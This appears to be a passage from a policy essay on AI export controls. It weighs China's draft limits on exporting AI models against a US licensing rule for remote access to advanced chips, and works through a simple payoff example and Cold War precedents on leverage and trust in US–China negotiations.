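On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. While the list is still a draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

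The draft applies when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is probably because running a model in Malaysia, for example, requires copying its weights to servers there, where a thief could steal them or the government could seize them. If the model stays on servers in Shanghai, a customer in Malaysia receives only its answers, and Beijing can order the company to cut that customer off.

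The American order against Fable 5 took the opposite approach and treated foreigners' access as something export law could restrict. China's approach is easier to apply, because officials need to check only where the weights are, not every user's nationality. It also lets Chinese companies keep their foreign customers. But criminals abroad can misuse the model, and foreign rivals can distil it, using only its answers. The draft therefore protects Chinese technology better than it protects people outside China from misuse.

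The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. New open-source exports would get a simplified licence. An official could in principle refuse that licence because a model gave real help with weapons, and this would be the last point at which refusal could work. The ministry would then have more control over published weights than the European Commission has, but only if it used the licence for safety. Officials who want Chinese models to spread around the world have little reason to refuse often.

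### The American rule on rented chips

China could not veto the next rule that affected its developers. Besides the home, host and market states, the country that controls the supply of chips has some power over a release. American export law still applies to advanced chips after they are sold, even when a company in Taiwan makes them and a company in Malaysia buys them. Earlier controls restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres outside China.

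Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of American chips. The United States can therefore restrict a Chinese company's work in a third country without the agreement of that country's government or China's.

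Together with China's draft, this could mean that a Chinese developer needs permission from both governments for the same servers. China would have to let a restricted model leave the country, and the United States would have to license the chips that run it.

The rule might slow Moonshot, a Beijing company that has published the weights of its Kimi models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would improve half as fast and fall another six months behind every year relative to a rival whose pace had not changed.

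This forecast comes from anonymous sources and describes a worst case, and the rule was only two weeks old in early December. If the forecast is right, one American regulation could slow a foreign developer's releases more than any summit has. The rule would slow them whether or not the models were dangerous, and Moonshot could not get its chips back by testing its models more carefully. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was considering even tighter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

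### Leverage and trust

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls make a deal more likely. They say China has little reason to accept a limit while it can catch up by racing, and that the controls make racing less attractive. Gan's model gives this argument some support, because in the model a pause cannot hold if the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

Critics reply that the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. An example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose China values racing at 60 and a joint limit on releases at 50, so it races. American controls cut the value of racing to 40. The United States then offers to lift the controls if China accepts the limit. If China accepts, it gets 50 if the United States keeps its word and 30 if the controls stay. If q is the chance that the United States keeps its word, accepting is worth 50q + 30(1 − q), which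 is more than 40 only if q is above 50%.

Suppose the United States tightens the controls, so that racing is worth 30 and a broken deal 20. China should then accept a deal if q is above a third, so the leverage has grown. But the tightening may also change China's estimate of q. If that estimate falls from 60% to 30%, China would have accepted the offer before the tightening but will refuse the one after it.

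The Cold War gives some support to each side. In November 1983 the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks on such weapons. The talks resumed in 1985, and a 1987 treaty abolished the missiles on both sides. The deployment probably helped produce the treaty, although a new Soviet leader mattered too. But the United States had offered since 1981 to give up its missiles if the Soviet Union did the same, so Soviet leaders knew what they could get in return. The chip rule, as reported, comes with no such offer.

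American and Chinese officials have traded concessions on export controls before. In the autumn of 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earths for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This is good evidence that a government can win concessions by offering to relax its controls. But each government got relief from the other's controls, which is much easier to agree on than a limit on its own developers.

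The claim about leverage also assumes that the United States wants a deal. If it uses a control mainly to preserve its lead, it offers China no terms to accept. On the day of the accord, Trump told reporters that the race with China would have no "second place". Asked about cooperation, he replied, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Over several years, the controls could also make an agreement harder to check, because each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip factories, which inspectors could enter only with its consent. In the short run, the November rule may make checking easier, because data-centre operators must find out which customers are Chinese and how much computing they use, information an inspector would also need.

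The rule requires licences rather than banning the business, so American officials could attach conditions. They could, for example, let a Chinese developer rent chips if it allowed an agreed outside evaluator to test its models before release. Beijing would want something similar from American developers, but the accord provides only for auditors that those companies choose.
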